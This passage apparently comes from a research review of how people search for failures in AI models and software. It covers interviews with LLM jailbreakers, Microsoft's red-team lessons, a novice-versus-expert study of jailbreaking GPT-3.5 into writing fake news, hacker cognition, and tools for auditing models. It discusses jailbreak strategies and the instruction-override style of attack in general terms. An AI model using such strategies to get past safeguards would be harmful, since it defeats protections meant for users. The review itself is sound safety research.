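A grid like this is easy to give to a colleague, and later researchers gave similar ones to machines. It also shows where nobody has looked. But it doesn't help find rows or columns that its author didn't think of. Adding combinations of attributes also makes the grid grow quickly, since the 21 pairs would need another 315 cells. Most of the expertise probably goes into choosing the two lists.

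### Short-lived techniques and poor records

Techniques went out of date during the interviews. Participants saw developers block approaches from week to week, and one said that a well-known kind of attack might have worked only from early to late 2022. By the time the paper came out, many of the techniques participants had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. Sharing techniques openly sped this up, since developers read the posts too.

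Strategies tend to last longer than the wording of particular attacks, though some probably outlast others. One participant expected attacks that depend on real ambiguity about what is appropriate to outlive those that simply tell a model to ignore its instructions. This seems right, because blocking every ambiguous request would also turn away people with good reasons for asking. Inie told Dolan that the wording of an attack is unlikely to transfer between models, while strategies and the reasoning behind them "typically transfer much better". This was her impression as a researcher, and the study didn't test it. Inie and colleagues also note that later classifications of attacks largely overlap with theirs, which suggests that the categories are stable but doesn't show that the strategies in them still work.

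Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the replies. One had a spreadsheet for comparing models, but another described their system as mostly "internally in my brain", and a third had material scattered across notes and software project pages. Many thought they ought to be more organised. The community's shared record consisted largely of screenshots, which people mostly post when an attack works. Anyone trying to learn from this material would see few of the failed attempts, so they couldn't work out how often any approach succeeded.

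### Microsoft's red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The first is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it. The team starts with the harm a failure could cause and works backwards to how someone might bring it about, whereas many of Inie's participants started with whatever they were curious about.

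Working backwards rules out a lot of tests. If a small model can't read encoded text, there is little point in hiding instructions in it. A model used for creative writing also needs different tests from the same model used to summarise patient records, where a mistake could do much more damage.

The second lesson is that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Attackers can also combine weaknesses in different parts of a product. In one video-processing application, Microsoft's team found the flaw in an outdated piece of ordinary software, not in the AI model. Inie and colleagues heard a similar account of simple methods from a professional red teamer, whose team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and done what Twitter users were doing. The two accounts may not be independent, since Inie's participants included people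 from Microsoft.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, because benchmarks measure harms that have already been defined. They recommend automation to test more widely, and their own team has moved from fully manual testing to testing with software. But they still want people to set priorities, judge replies in specialised fields and notice when an output makes them uncomfortable. Their remaining lessons are that harms such as bias are common but hard to measure, that language models worsen existing security risks and add new ones, and that the work is never finished.

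Some of the team's tests involve no attacker. Testers have played users in distress to see how a chatbot responds, and Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it. To look for gender bias in an image generator, testers described people at work without giving their sex and sent each description 50 times. If a prompt triggers a failure 5% of the time, sending it 50 times raises the chance of seeing the failure at least once from 5% to 92%.

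These lessons are the team's own interpretation of its experience. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare operations that started from a harm with ones that didn't, so the advice is plausible but untested. A team that works backwards from harms may also miss those it didn't think of.

### What dataset builders overlook

Many researchers attack models only with datasets of hostile prompts, never in conversation. They build these datasets or reuse existing ones, and anyone can then run the prompts against a model. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 such practitioners, 20 of whom saw red teaming as a search through a vast space of prompts. These 20 cared about how many attacks succeeded, how much of the space they covered and how varied the prompts were. The other two, who came from language processing, treated red teaming more like detecting offensive or contradictory text.

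Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single messages. A dataset of single messages can record a technique but not the judgement about when to use it. It also can't contain escalation, or any decision that depends on the model's last reply, so it leaves out much of what Inie's participants described.

The researchers conclude that practitioners overlook the context in which people use a model, the type of interaction, and who the users are. Participants rarely asked whom a reply might harm, for example whether it would affect a teenager differently from an adult. Ten of the 22 participants reused existing datasets and so tended to adopt someone else's definition of harm. One found that an existing dataset of over 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same actions reworded. None of the participants had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming, although one said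 that machines couldn't reliably judge some specialised answers.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend narrowing the search to realistic situations and particular communities, which resembles Microsoft's advice to start from where people will use a system. All of the study's 22 participants had a computer science background, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so their blind spots may be those of academic dataset builders more than of red teamers in general.

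Testers sometimes know about a gap in their testing that their employer won't let them fill. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with red teamers. They found that organisational resistance and inertia made red teaming less effective, and that subtler risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after release. More than half the participants had under a year's experience, so the study is better evidence about working conditions than about expert skill. Researchers studying what a company's red team tests shouldn't assume that the testers chose it.

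### How far expertise predicts success

None of these interviews compared experts with novices, but *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did. In that study, 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to write a believable fake news story. Participants rated their own knowledge of such attacks from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less counted as novices, and the other 46 as experts. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, and everyone could try as often as they liked.

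Experts tended to succeed more often and get more detailed stories, while some novices failed every time. But many novices succeeded, and Yu and colleagues stress that people often did so regardless of expertise. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.12), although the study may well have been too small to detect a modest effect.

Novices and experts differed most clearly in how they began. Thirty-nine of the 46 novices opened by asking directly for the fake story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts, and the model refused every time. Nearly half the novices then made small changes to the request, which also failed. Most experts knew that asking directly would fail, and 41 of the 46 imitated attacks already in circulation. (The paper gives this as 95.3%, but 41 out of 46 is 89.1%.) Novices' prompts were more varied and included a new kind of pretext, perhaps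 because novices had seen fewer examples to copy. Expertise seems to have saved people from wasted attempts but narrowed what they tried, and a training course that teaches experts' favourite attacks could do the same.

The experiment probably understates how much expertise helps. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, and nobody checked the ratings against past results. The experiment used one weakly defended model, and many novices could do the task, which left experts little room to do better. Yu and colleagues also told participants to put each query in a separate conversation, so experts couldn't escalate over several turns and had little use for their skill at reading a model's replies.

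Inie and colleagues, by contrast, describe strategies in rich detail but don't measure their success. They recruited people who were prominent online, and a funny or shocking screenshot may attract more attention than an important finding. The sample was also mostly male. The researchers approached 12 practitioners who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part. This could affect which failures appear in the interviews, since people may be quicker to notice harms that they or their friends have experienced. All 28 participants were working with models that are now about four years old. Today's models work as agents and carry out long tasks, so they can fail in ways the participants had little reason to consider.

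Combining the studies doesn't show which strategies succeed, because the testers were doing such different things. Feffer and colleagues found that even two exercises testing the same system for the same class of harm may give testers almost entirely different instructions. The live demonstrations couldn't have shown which strategies succeed either. If each of the 28 participants gave one, there would be fewer than three per strategy on average, and people asked to show their work will usually choose something they expect to succeed. To find out which strategies work, researchers would need logs of every attempt, including failed ones, by testers with the same target and the same amount of time.

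## Cognitive studies of security testers

Researchers have carried out cognitive task analyses of people who hack ordinary software and of reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. Nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis of AI red teamers. Inie and colleagues came closest with their interviews, but they didn't take each participant back through one real incident in detail.

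Software security testers are a useful comparison because they also search a huge space for rare failures, using techniques that developers keep blocking. They are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can plant a flaw in a program and know for certain who found it. Capture-the-flag competitions, a popular form of training, work this way. The organisers hide a string of text called a flag behind each planted flaw, and players submit the flag to prove they exploited it.

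### What hackers say guides them

In June 2026 the security company Bugcrowd published a blog post by Andrew Wilson about interviews with 15 recognised hackers. Wilson is the company's vice-president for offensive AI, according to *Bugcrowd Blog*, Plushcap's index of the company's posts. He did the research for a PhD and was about to present it at a conference on naturalistic decision making, the field that grew out of work like Klein's with fire commanders.

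The 15 participants were security consultants, capture-the-flag competitors and bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for each flaw they report. Each chose one past job. Wilson took them back through it using the Critical Decision Method, asking what had caught their attention, whether they had been short of time or hit dead ends, and which earlier experiences had come to mind.

Twelve of the 15 hackers never mentioned methodology as a factor in their decisions, although the industry has spent over a decade writing frameworks and step-by-step testing guides. They described drawing on past experience instead. A former software engineer recognised a type of flaw because they had once written that kind of faulty code. A competition player approached a website's login process like a similar puzzle from a contest. A consultant concentrated on one area because earlier clients had had problems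 there with the same supplier's products. The other three hackers said that methodologies helped them organise and report their work, but that they didn't follow one while testing.

Wilson concludes that varied experience produces expertise and that a methodology only gives beginners a starting point. Bugcrowd has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells the services of a crowd of hackers with varied backgrounds. Wilson writes that the finding validates such platforms. The post is a short preview that doesn't explain how Wilson chose the 15 or analysed their answers.

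The interview itself may have produced some of the result. Wilson asked specifically about past experiences, so people would naturally describe them. Hackers who didn't mention a methodology may still use one, because someone who learned a checklist ten years ago might still follow much of it without noticing. The hackers also chose which cases to describe, and people tend to remember the hunches that turned out to be right.

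Stahl (2025) makes a milder version of the claim in *Intuition in Penetration Testing*, a master's thesis based on interviews with 11 penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems. Stahl found that intuition was vital but usually accompanied methodical testing. The testers' intuition seemed to develop through experience, mentoring and emotional resilience.

Neither study compared experts with anyone else. Votipka's doctoral dissertation did, using cognitive task analysis to compare hackers with ordinary software testers, who check programs for faults of all kinds. The two groups followed the same process but differed in the variety of security experience that informed their searches. This supports Wilson's conclusion better than the 12 out of 15 figure does. If non-experts already follow the experts' process, a written description of it won't help them much, but a collection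 of past flaws and the signs that revealed them might.

Two people can appear to follow the same process because the description of it is vague. Almost anyone looking for a flaw will gather information, form a guess and test it. The expert's advantage could still lie in how they carry out each step, and finding out requires close observation.

### Watching reverse engineers work

In *A Task Analysis of Static Binary Reverse Engineering for Security*, Nyre-Yu, Butler and Bolstad (2022) of Sandia National Laboratories observed 12 reverse engineers at a large company. Each participant had up to two hours to find a way past the checks in a small program that unlocked a device. Participants could read the program's machine code but not run it, and they thought aloud as they worked. The flaw was that anyone who started the program with more than five arguments (pieces of input) could unlock the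 device without a valid password.

Only four of the 12 participants found the flaw, taking between 57 and 93 minutes. None of the four participants with more than ten years' experience found it. This doesn't show that experience hurts, because if experience made no difference, all four successes would still fall among the eight less experienced participants about 14% of the time. Eleven participants also said they were out of practice with the required software or some of its features, and the researchers weren't trying to measure performance. But the result fits Klein and MacGregor's warning that years of service are a poor guide to expertise.

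Nyre-Yu and colleagues divided the recordings into statements and actions, which they sorted into seven kinds, such as stating a goal, making a guess or testing one. Gathering information was by far the most common, with 574 instances. Participants made 263 guesses, but the researchers recorded only 145 instances of testing or assessing one. Participants may have tested some guesses silently.

Earlier researchers had divided reverse engineering into three phases. In one version, the analyst gets an overview, forms hypotheses and then runs focused experiments. Nyre-Yu and colleagues found instead that participants jumped back and forth between kinds of thinking and shared no common sequence. A fixed list of steps would therefore misdescribe how they worked. A record of what they were trying to find out and what made them change direction would be more accurate.

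Participants did share some goals. All 12 tried to work out how the program checked passwords and how it used the time since the last login, and ten looked at how it granted privileges. The instructions had mentioned all three, and 11 people reread them, three of them six times. But the way to break in was through the number of arguments, and examining that was not one of the shared goals. The description of the program's intended behavior may have drawn attention away from what else it could do. An AI red teamer who starts from a developer's published rules for a model could make the same mistake.

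The ReSCIND programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, aims to defend computer networks by exploiting attackers' psychological weaknesses. *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cognitive Task Analysis Study Cover Sheet* (Gluck, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes an IARPA-funded project in which researchers interviewed and observed five experts for 4.5 hours each. In the first session, each expert drew a task diagram of a capture-the-flag competition, listed the decisions and information each step needed, and mapped what they believed caused what. In the second, they recounted a recent competition and attempted two challenges while thinking aloud. Software recorded their keystrokes, mouse clicks and commands.

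This design lets the researchers compare what experts say they do with what they then do, which interviews alone can't show. However, the cover sheet mostly describes the data and gives almost no findings about how the five experts searched. The study used ten challenges, and no two experts attempted the same one, so it can't separate differences between experts from differences between challenges. The challenges were designed to trigger biases such as anchoring (relying too heavily on one piece of information), so they may not represent ordinary work. AI researchers could copy the method, but they should give every tester the same model.

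### Stopping too early and persisting too long

Radiologists are more likely to miss an abnormality when the image contains another one, an effect called satisfaction of search. A security tester might ease off in the same way after a good first find. Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025), in *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, looked for the effect in 17 university students. The students attacked a website that contained eight hidden flags. They had no time limit and didn't know how many flags there were. The researchers promised them $2 per flag but paid everyone the same.

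Two of the researchers later read the students' accounts of how the task had gone and classed six of the 17 as satisfied that they had finished. These six found an estimated two fewer flags than the others (p = 0.029). Yang and colleagues report this as 25% fewer. Two flags are a quarter of the eight available, so that figure is correct only if the other students found all eight.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to satisfaction of search, but they sorted the students afterwards instead of assigning them to groups at random. A student who knows fewer kinds of attack will find fewer flags and may also see nothing left to try, so a lack of skill could explain both the satisfaction and the low score. A proper test would give some testers an easy first flaw and others none, then compare how often each group found a harder one.

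More worryingly, the same study suggests that testers may not be good judges of when they are done. Students' ratings of their own success were not significantly related to how many flags they found, and more experienced students were about as likely as others to be satisfied when they stopped. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, it would be sensible for a red team to set its stopping rule before the search begins, so that satisfaction with a find doesn't influence when it stops.

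The students also tended to find two flaws of the same kind in a row. Some of this would happen by chance, because four of the eight flags involved the same kind of flaw. Recognition would also produce this pattern, since someone who has just found one flaw knows what the next one of that kind might look like. The habit is efficient when flaws cluster but wastes effort otherwise.

Yang and colleagues did not find every bias they looked for. In another task, students could keep their winnings or risk them on a harder challenge, and nobody quit for fear of losing the money. The sums were small, and some students said the pressure motivated them.

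A much larger dataset gives evidence on the opposite error, persisting too long. In *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions*, Carreira, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) analysed 525,771 answers that 26,716 people submitted to picoCTF, an educational site. They argue that players showed the sunk cost fallacy, continuing because of the effort they had already spent. Players often kept submitting answers to a challenge after several failures, even though their chances of success fell with each one.

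The model that Carreira and colleagues fitted helps show how unreasonable this persistence was. A player with no failed attempts had a 76.5% chance of success, and each failure multiplied the odds by about 0.54. The chance was therefore roughly 34% after three failures, the median number, and 13% after five. On a practice site where a wrong answer presumably has little consequence, a one-in-three chance seems good enough to justify another try. Some people made more than 20 failed attempts, which is harder to defend, but they may have been learning between tries. Carreira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their analysis correlational. To show a fallacy, they would need to know what players could have gained by switching to another challenge.

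Their second bias is availability, or favouring whatever comes most easily to mind. The evidence is that players sometimes found the right answer but submitted it without the label the site requires. This happened at least once in 165 of the 378 challenges, but on average it accounted for only 2% of wrong answers. The mistake looks more like carelessness at the end of a successful search than a bias in where people search. Most of the players who gave their status were students, so we can learn less about expert hackers from the half a million records than we might expect from a dataset of that size.

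### Whether expertise helps at all

The hackers' accounts seem to conflict with the finding in *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (Ivory, Towse and colleagues, 2026) that expertise had little effect on people's ability to detect security flaws. The researchers gave 37 freelance programmers eight short pieces of Python code. Six contained a security flaw caused by a function that behaves differently than a programmer would expect. Participants had to work out what the code would do and then answer a multiple-choice question about it.

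The flaws made the puzzles much harder, lowering the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 3.5. But neither programming experience nor security knowledge significantly predicted how many puzzles people solved. Ivory and colleagues' Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations fit the data, favoured "no effect" by about 11 to 1 for programming experience and by more than 100 to 1 for security knowledge.

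However, Ivory and colleagues advertised the job as a code review and hid their interest in security, so the participants weren't hunting for flaws. A hacker starts by assuming that something is wrong and tries to find it. Each puzzle also had at most 21 lines, so the programmers didn't need to decide where to look. Wilson's hackers said their experience helped them make that decision, so an experiment that removes it can't contradict them.

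The sample was also a poor one for detecting an effect of expertise. The researchers checked that participants could program but didn't select anyone for a record of finding vulnerabilities, so the results may not show how well expert hackers would do. Participants averaged about six years of programming experience, and the study measured security expertise by asking them about their own knowledge and how often they used it.

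Ivory and colleagues also suspect that some participants used ChatGPT. On a well-known test of whether people question an intuitive answer, 78% got every question right, compared with 17% in the original research. If those participants used ChatGPT on the code as well, their own experience would matter less.

The experiment suggests that people can know about a type of flaw and still not notice it when nobody has asked them to look. Ivory and colleagues cite studies in which asking developers to consider security led them to write safer code. Red teamers are always asked to look for failures, but people using an AI model for ordinary work aren't, so a company shouldn't expect its security experts to notice a model's failures during such work.

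A real contradiction would require recognised hackers and ordinary programmers to search the same unfamiliar program, knowing that it contained flaws, and to do equally well. None of these studies tested that. Votipka compared the two groups but did not measure their success on a shared target. The Sandia researchers used a shared target but recruited only experienced analysts.

### What carries over to AI models

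Some of the hackers' experience applies directly, because AI products contain a lot of ordinary software. For example, Microsoft's red team found a flaw in an outdated component of a video application, which a conventional hacker might have spotted from past jobs. This experience is harder to apply when the failure is in the model itself.

A reverse engineer who suspects a flaw in a program can usually confirm it by tracing the instructions that cause it. A language model has no equivalent code to read, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Researchers can sometimes trace a reply to patterns inside the model, but most red teamers see only the reply. A software flaw also tends to work the same way each time, whereas a model may fail once and then behave well on the same input.

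Testing a guess about a model therefore takes far more repetition than testing one about software. Suppose a tester thinks a formal tone makes a model more likely to fail, and sees three failures in ten formal messages and one in ten casual ones. If tone made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear more than half the time. A software tester might settle a similar question with one careful reading. In the Sandia study, the experts' guesses already far outnumbered their recorded tests, and AI red teamers have more reason to skip tests because each one takes more work.

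This weakens the case for trusting an AI red teamer's sense of recognition. The former engineer in Wilson's study had written similar code, so he or she knew why the faulty code was faulty. A red teamer may know only that a certain kind of question worked on three earlier models. Someone who has trained models and seen which shortcuts they learn would be the closest match to the engineer, so such people may be worth including on a red team even if they have little practice at attacking.

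Noticing when a system departs from its expected behaviour is another form of recognition, and it probably carries over better. Schaltegger, Ambuehl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Critical Role of Expert Intuition in Cyber Incident Response*, interviewed 23 people who respond to cyberattacks and found that they noticed such departures as well as events that matched a known kind of attack. To notice a departure, a tester needs to know what is normal but not what caused the departure. Someone who has read thousands of a model's ordinary replies could plausibly develop this sense, although a new version of the model might behave differently enough to make that sense unreliable.

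The software studies are of little help in understanding how people test a model through conversation. The Sandia participants read a program that stayed the same however they approached it, but a chatbot's next reply depends on everything the tester has already written. *When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that because generative AI is opaque, red teamers have to test it by interacting with it, often while playing a malicious person. This skill may be closer to interviewing or acting than to reverse engineering, in which case cognitive task analyses of hackers would not capture it.

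Deciding when to stop testing is also harder with a model. Yang and colleagues could count how many of eight flags a student had missed, but nobody knows how many failures a language model has, or even how to count them. According to an interview in Security Magazine, the risk often comes from how a model interacts with users and other systems, not from a single technical flaw. Researchers could solve part of this problem by planting known behaviours in a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and checking which of these testers had missed when they felt finished.

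## Studies of engineers and users looking for errors in models

Engineers were looking for errors in AI models long before anyone red teamed a chatbot. Most of them wanted to improve a model rather than attack it, so they studied its mistakes on ordinary inputs. But they had the same problem as red teamers, because there were too many inputs to test and no list of what was wrong. Researchers who studied these engineers looked closely at the middle of a search, when someone has seen an odd output and is trying to work out what it means. We learn much less about that part from the interviews with red teamers.

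### From a surprise to an explanation

Sensemaking is the process of turning scattered observations into an explanation that someone can check. Pirolli and Card studied data analysts through cognitive task analysis, and in 2005 they described sensemaking as two connected loops. In one, the analyst gathers information, and in the other, they use it to build and revise an explanation.

*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to data scientists trying to understand how an AI model behaves. Its framework has four stages: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. An error from *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain them. The researchers watched an expert test a model that labels text as positive or negative, and the model labelled "My best friend got married, but I wasn't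 invited" as positive.

That label is the surprise. It surprised the expert only because they already had an opinion about the right answer.

Next, the person collects more examples and sorts them into groups, or schemas. They might have one group for sentences in which bad news follows good news, one for sentences in which good news follows bad, and one for sentences about weddings. These groups limit which explanations the person thinks of. Someone who files the error under "weddings" may never notice that the order of the news matters.

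A hypothesis is a guess about the cause that predicts what the model will do with new inputs. The expert guessed that the model would mislabel any sentence with a positive first half and a negative second half. Another expert made a similar guess after the model failed on "They give their best effort, but they are always late". But both this sentence and the wedding sentence contain the word "best", so the model might just be reacting to positive words. A tester could find out by changing one thing at a time. If the model still gets the wedding sentence wrong without "best", that word can't be the whole explanation. If it gets the sentence right when the negative half comes first, order probably matters.

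In the assessment stage, the person decides what the finding means for the model's use. Managers often praise employees before criticising them, so this error could make many critical staff reviews look positive. The same error might matter little for one-line film reviews.

Researchers divide the last two stages differently. Rastogi and colleagues include testing a guess in the hypothesis stage and use "assessment" for judging a model's overall impact. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses "assessment" for checking the hypotheses, and its process starts with collecting inputs and outputs instead of with a surprise. Either way, a tester has to do both jobs, and people often move back and forth between stages.

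Cabrera and colleagues built a tool called AIFinnity around their framework. They asked 10 data scientists to think aloud while using it to choose a model that writes captions for images. Participants found and checked a variety of behaviours, and the researchers concluded that the tool's workflow reflected how participants thought. This is weak support for the framework, because a tool designed around the four stages will lead people through them. Interviews with engineers who used their own tools are a better guide to what people do without prompting.

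### Where engineers' surprises come from

In *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build machine learning systems, from data scientists to the heads of small companies. All 18 tried to raise overall scores such as accuracy, but they knew a model could score well on test data and still do badly in real use. Eleven tested their models on inputs they had made up. Ten built small test sets to see how common a suspected failure was. For example, one voice-assistant company checked how its model handled common typing errors before each release. Eight participants did no detailed testing of this kind, though they all wanted to.

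The inputs an engineer makes up reflect what they already suspect, so other people are valuable for revealing failures the engineer didn't expect. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners at Apple for *Angler*. The practitioners found suspected failures through users' reports, by brainstorming with specialists, and by comparing what users sent to a model with its training data.

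One of them showed an app to other people and discovered that its model gave the same label to images containing hands, often wrongly. The standard test had missed this because the test images came from the same source as the training images. In both sets, hands tended to appear in images for which that label was correct, so a model that relied on hands would score well. The error appeared only when someone used images from elsewhere.

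Users' complaints can be hard to investigate, though. Twelve of the 18 participants in the Zeno study worked in teams where customer service staff passed complaints to engineers. The engineers struggled to reproduce the failures because most complaints described a single incident or described the problem only broadly. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a platform meant to help users report failures in a form that engineers can act on. Engineers also lose their own findings. Like the red teamers who kept their records in their heads, they often analysed models with one-off scripts that nobody else on the team saw.

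*Debugging as Evidence-Driven Reasoning* (Chen, Zhu and Faust, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who write code to process data, including analysts and neuroscientists. They often started debugging because a result looked wrong, although the program had run normally. One participant expected a query to return 207 users and got 200. Without an expected figure, the participant would have had no reason to investigate. The 3% difference would have been easy to ignore, but it came from a systematic error in how the data assigned users to marketing channels.

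These nine people weren't testing AI models, but testers of language models face a harder version of the same problem. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, and testers often have no equivalent of 207 to compare it with. Subject specialists are more likely to know roughly what a right answer would look like, which is a good reason to include them on a red team.

Chen and colleagues' participants rarely found the cause of an error in one place. They checked outputs, error logs and explanations from AI tools or websites against one another. They also ran programs in pieces to find the step where the data went wrong. A tester who sees only a chatbot's final reply can't check intermediate steps this way, but one working with an AI agent can often inspect each action it took.

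### The check that engineers skip

In *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven computer vision engineers with four to eleven years' experience and broke their work down using hierarchical task analysis. The engineers looked at overall scores, found images that the model handled badly, studied one or more of them and guessed what was causing the errors. They seldom checked the guess. Instead, they changed the model, the data or the way they measured success, and then looked for an improvement.

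This shortcut can make sense for an engineer, whose goal is a better model. But an improvement doesn't show that the guess was right. If an engineer adds 5,000 photos taken at night and the score rises, the model may have needed more photos of any kind. Auditors can't use the shortcut, because they are trying to describe accurately what the model does.

One of the seven engineers worked on a model that located food in photos. The burgers it handled worst all had other food in the background, such as fries or bread. The engineer couldn't tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the problem.

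The engineer could have first checked how many of the burgers that the model located correctly also came with fries. If 80% did, finding fries in the failures would mean little. The engineer could then have compared the model's failure rates on burgers alone, burgers with fries, burgers with bread and burgers with both. If those rates were 5%, 20%, 6% and 21%, fries would be the likely cause, since they add 15 percentage points with or without bread. But the real cause could still be something that often accompanies fries, such as a red plastic basket.

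Such comparisons take a lot of work when nobody has labelled which photos contain fries. Another engineer spent one to two hours picking out images by hand and kept a file listing the ones with particular facial features. Engineers typically did this when they had to justify a large request for data to another team. So they may know how to test a guess but decide that it isn't worth the time. The reverse engineers at Sandia, who also made far more guesses than recorded tests, may have made the same trade-off.

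### Leading an AI assistant or following it

An AI assistant might help people with less experience through these steps. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight students a faulty machine learning program and let them use ChatGPT freely for one hour while thinking aloud. The students knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts. The program trained a model to predict whether a person had a high income. The researchers had planted or left in three problems: the model fitted its training data too closely, the data hadn't been shuffled before the program split it into training and test sets, and one income group had too few examples.

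Every student fixed or tried to fix at least one of the three problems, but only two solved them all. The researchers scored each student's model with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the people it is meant to find without wrongly including many others. The original program scored 0.16, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse.

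Bo and colleagues separated exchanges in which the student led ChatGPT from those in which the student followed it. Students led when they had an idea about the cause of the problem and asked a specific question, and followed when they asked what was wrong with the code and tried what ChatGPT suggested. Four of the five highest scorers led in at least half of their exchanges.

Leading the assistant was also risky. One student asked for code to rescale the data, which this type of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it. In the framework's terms, ChatGPT helped the student act on a bad hypothesis instead of testing it. When students asked broad questions, ChatGPT sometimes replied with more than ten suggestions, and they struggled to choose among them.

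The students' scores on a short quiz about machine learning correlated strongly with their final results (r = 0.93), but their ratings of their own experience didn't. With only eight people, the true correlation for the quiz could plausibly be from about 0.65 to 0.99, and even the low end suggests that the quiz was informative. This contrast is another reason to distrust the self-ratings used to separate novices from experts in the fake-news study.

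The assistant was GPT-4o mini, and a current model could probably fix all three problems without a student. The students' difficulty in judging suggestions is more likely to last. A novice red teamer with an AI assistant will also have to decide which of its suggestions to follow, and the assistant may be most likely to agree when the novice is wrong.

### Where users look for bias

Twitter users once suspected that the site's automatic image cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They tested it with their own pictures and posted evidence for and against one another's theories. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues studied how users investigate algorithms in this way in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022). They chose 23 participants aged 20 to 64 from 65 volunteers, aiming for a wide range of backgrounds and starting with people from marginalised groups.

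Each participant began with a think-aloud interview of about an hour using Google Images. The researchers first asked them to search for pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding, because they expected the results to be skewed. Participants usually noticed the bias the researchers had in mind and often pointed out others, such as the lack of disabled people in the wedding pictures. They then made up their own searches.

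In the next phase, 22 of the participants kept a diary for 14 days, in which they could report possible bias or harm on any online system. They submitted 160 reports, each with a screenshot and an explanation. Seventy-four came from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. The researchers paid $5 per report for up to six reports, but participants averaged more than seven, so some kept submitting reports without pay.

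Only 77 of the 160 reports both connected the problem to an algorithm and described it as harmful. The researchers had encouraged people to send in cases they weren't sure about, so the low number isn't a sign of carelessness. A company that invited reports in the same way would have to sort through many of them to find the ones that met both criteria.

Some participants then met in four workshops of three to five people to judge a selection of the reports. They picked the ones they thought most important and wrote about them together. Their discussions often revealed that a report was missing information. One report described a search for ear piercings that returned only pictures of white women, and a participant wondered whether the pictures came from a company's advertisement. A group discussing YouTube recommendations wanted to know the user's age, gender, search history and advertising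 settings, because without them they couldn't tell whether the algorithm treated everyone this way or had adapted to one person.

DeVos and colleagues used all three phases of their study to build a model of the process with three stages: search inspiration, sensemaking and remediation. In search inspiration, people get an idea of where to look. In sensemaking, they interpret what they find, and in remediation they try to avoid or correct it. People can move from any stage to any other. For instance, someone thinking about how to fix a result may start to doubt that it was biased. People's existing beliefs and the website's features affect every stage.

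Search inspiration is what leads a person to look in a particular place. Cabrera and colleagues' framework leaves this out and starts with the surprise the person finds there. Seventeen of DeVos and colleagues' 23 participants drew on their own background, people they knew, or things they had read or watched. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to show mostly men. Another participant searched for "gamer" because they had often talked with their partner about how few women play video games. A third searched for maids because of a film about Black domestic workers.

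DeVos and colleagues suggest matching auditors to problems they have experience of, and choosing groups of auditors with varied experience. Some of the knowledge in the examples was second-hand. The person who searched for "gamer" was using what their partner had told them, so people can pass on at least some ideas about where to look to others who haven't had the same experience.

However, the study gives stronger evidence that people use their experience to decide where to look than that doing so makes their search more successful. The researchers counted how many people mentioned their experience, but didn't compare how often people with and without a particular experience found the related bias. They had also deliberately recruited people with different identities and began by asking them about bias in their own lives, which probably brought such experiences to mind.

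Experience could mislead people too. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a certain bias, then concluded on little or no evidence that it was there. Others disagreed about similar results. One person thought the pictures of beautiful women represented every race, while another saw no variety in skin tone. Finding one or two people from a group convinced some participants that the results were fair and others that they weren't.

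Counting the pictures would resolve only part of this disagreement. If 80% of the people in a profession and 80% of the people in its search results are men, participants who wanted results to match reality would call the results fair, while those who wanted more varied results would still object. An audit report that just calls the results biased doesn't show which standard the auditor used, so it should give both the proportion and the standard.

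Fourteen participants tested their impressions by making comparisons. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed. Google Images makes such comparisons easy because it shows dozens of results at once. Chatbots usually give one reply at a time, so a user could see a biased reply every day without noticing the pattern. Someone looking for this kind of bias in a chatbot would have to collect many replies and compare them.

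### Turning a hunch into a batch of tests

A tool can make a guess easier to check. In AdaTest, a language model suggests tests for another model. Rastogi and colleagues added experts' strategies to it to build AdaTest++. They first watched six researchers, who had each studied algorithms' effects on society for more than seven years, look for errors in a model that labels text as positive or negative. The experts used two main strategies. They chose areas to test based on what they knew about language models or the subject. One, for example, remembered research showing that models handle negation badly. And when they found a failure, they guessed its cause and tested the guess.

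The researchers turned these strategies into five fill-in templates. Three let a user ask for tests in a certain style about a certain subject, tests that use a particular phrase, or sentences that follow a pattern with a gap for the language model to fill. With the other two, the user can ask for more tests like ones they have selected, or for a list of topics to explore.

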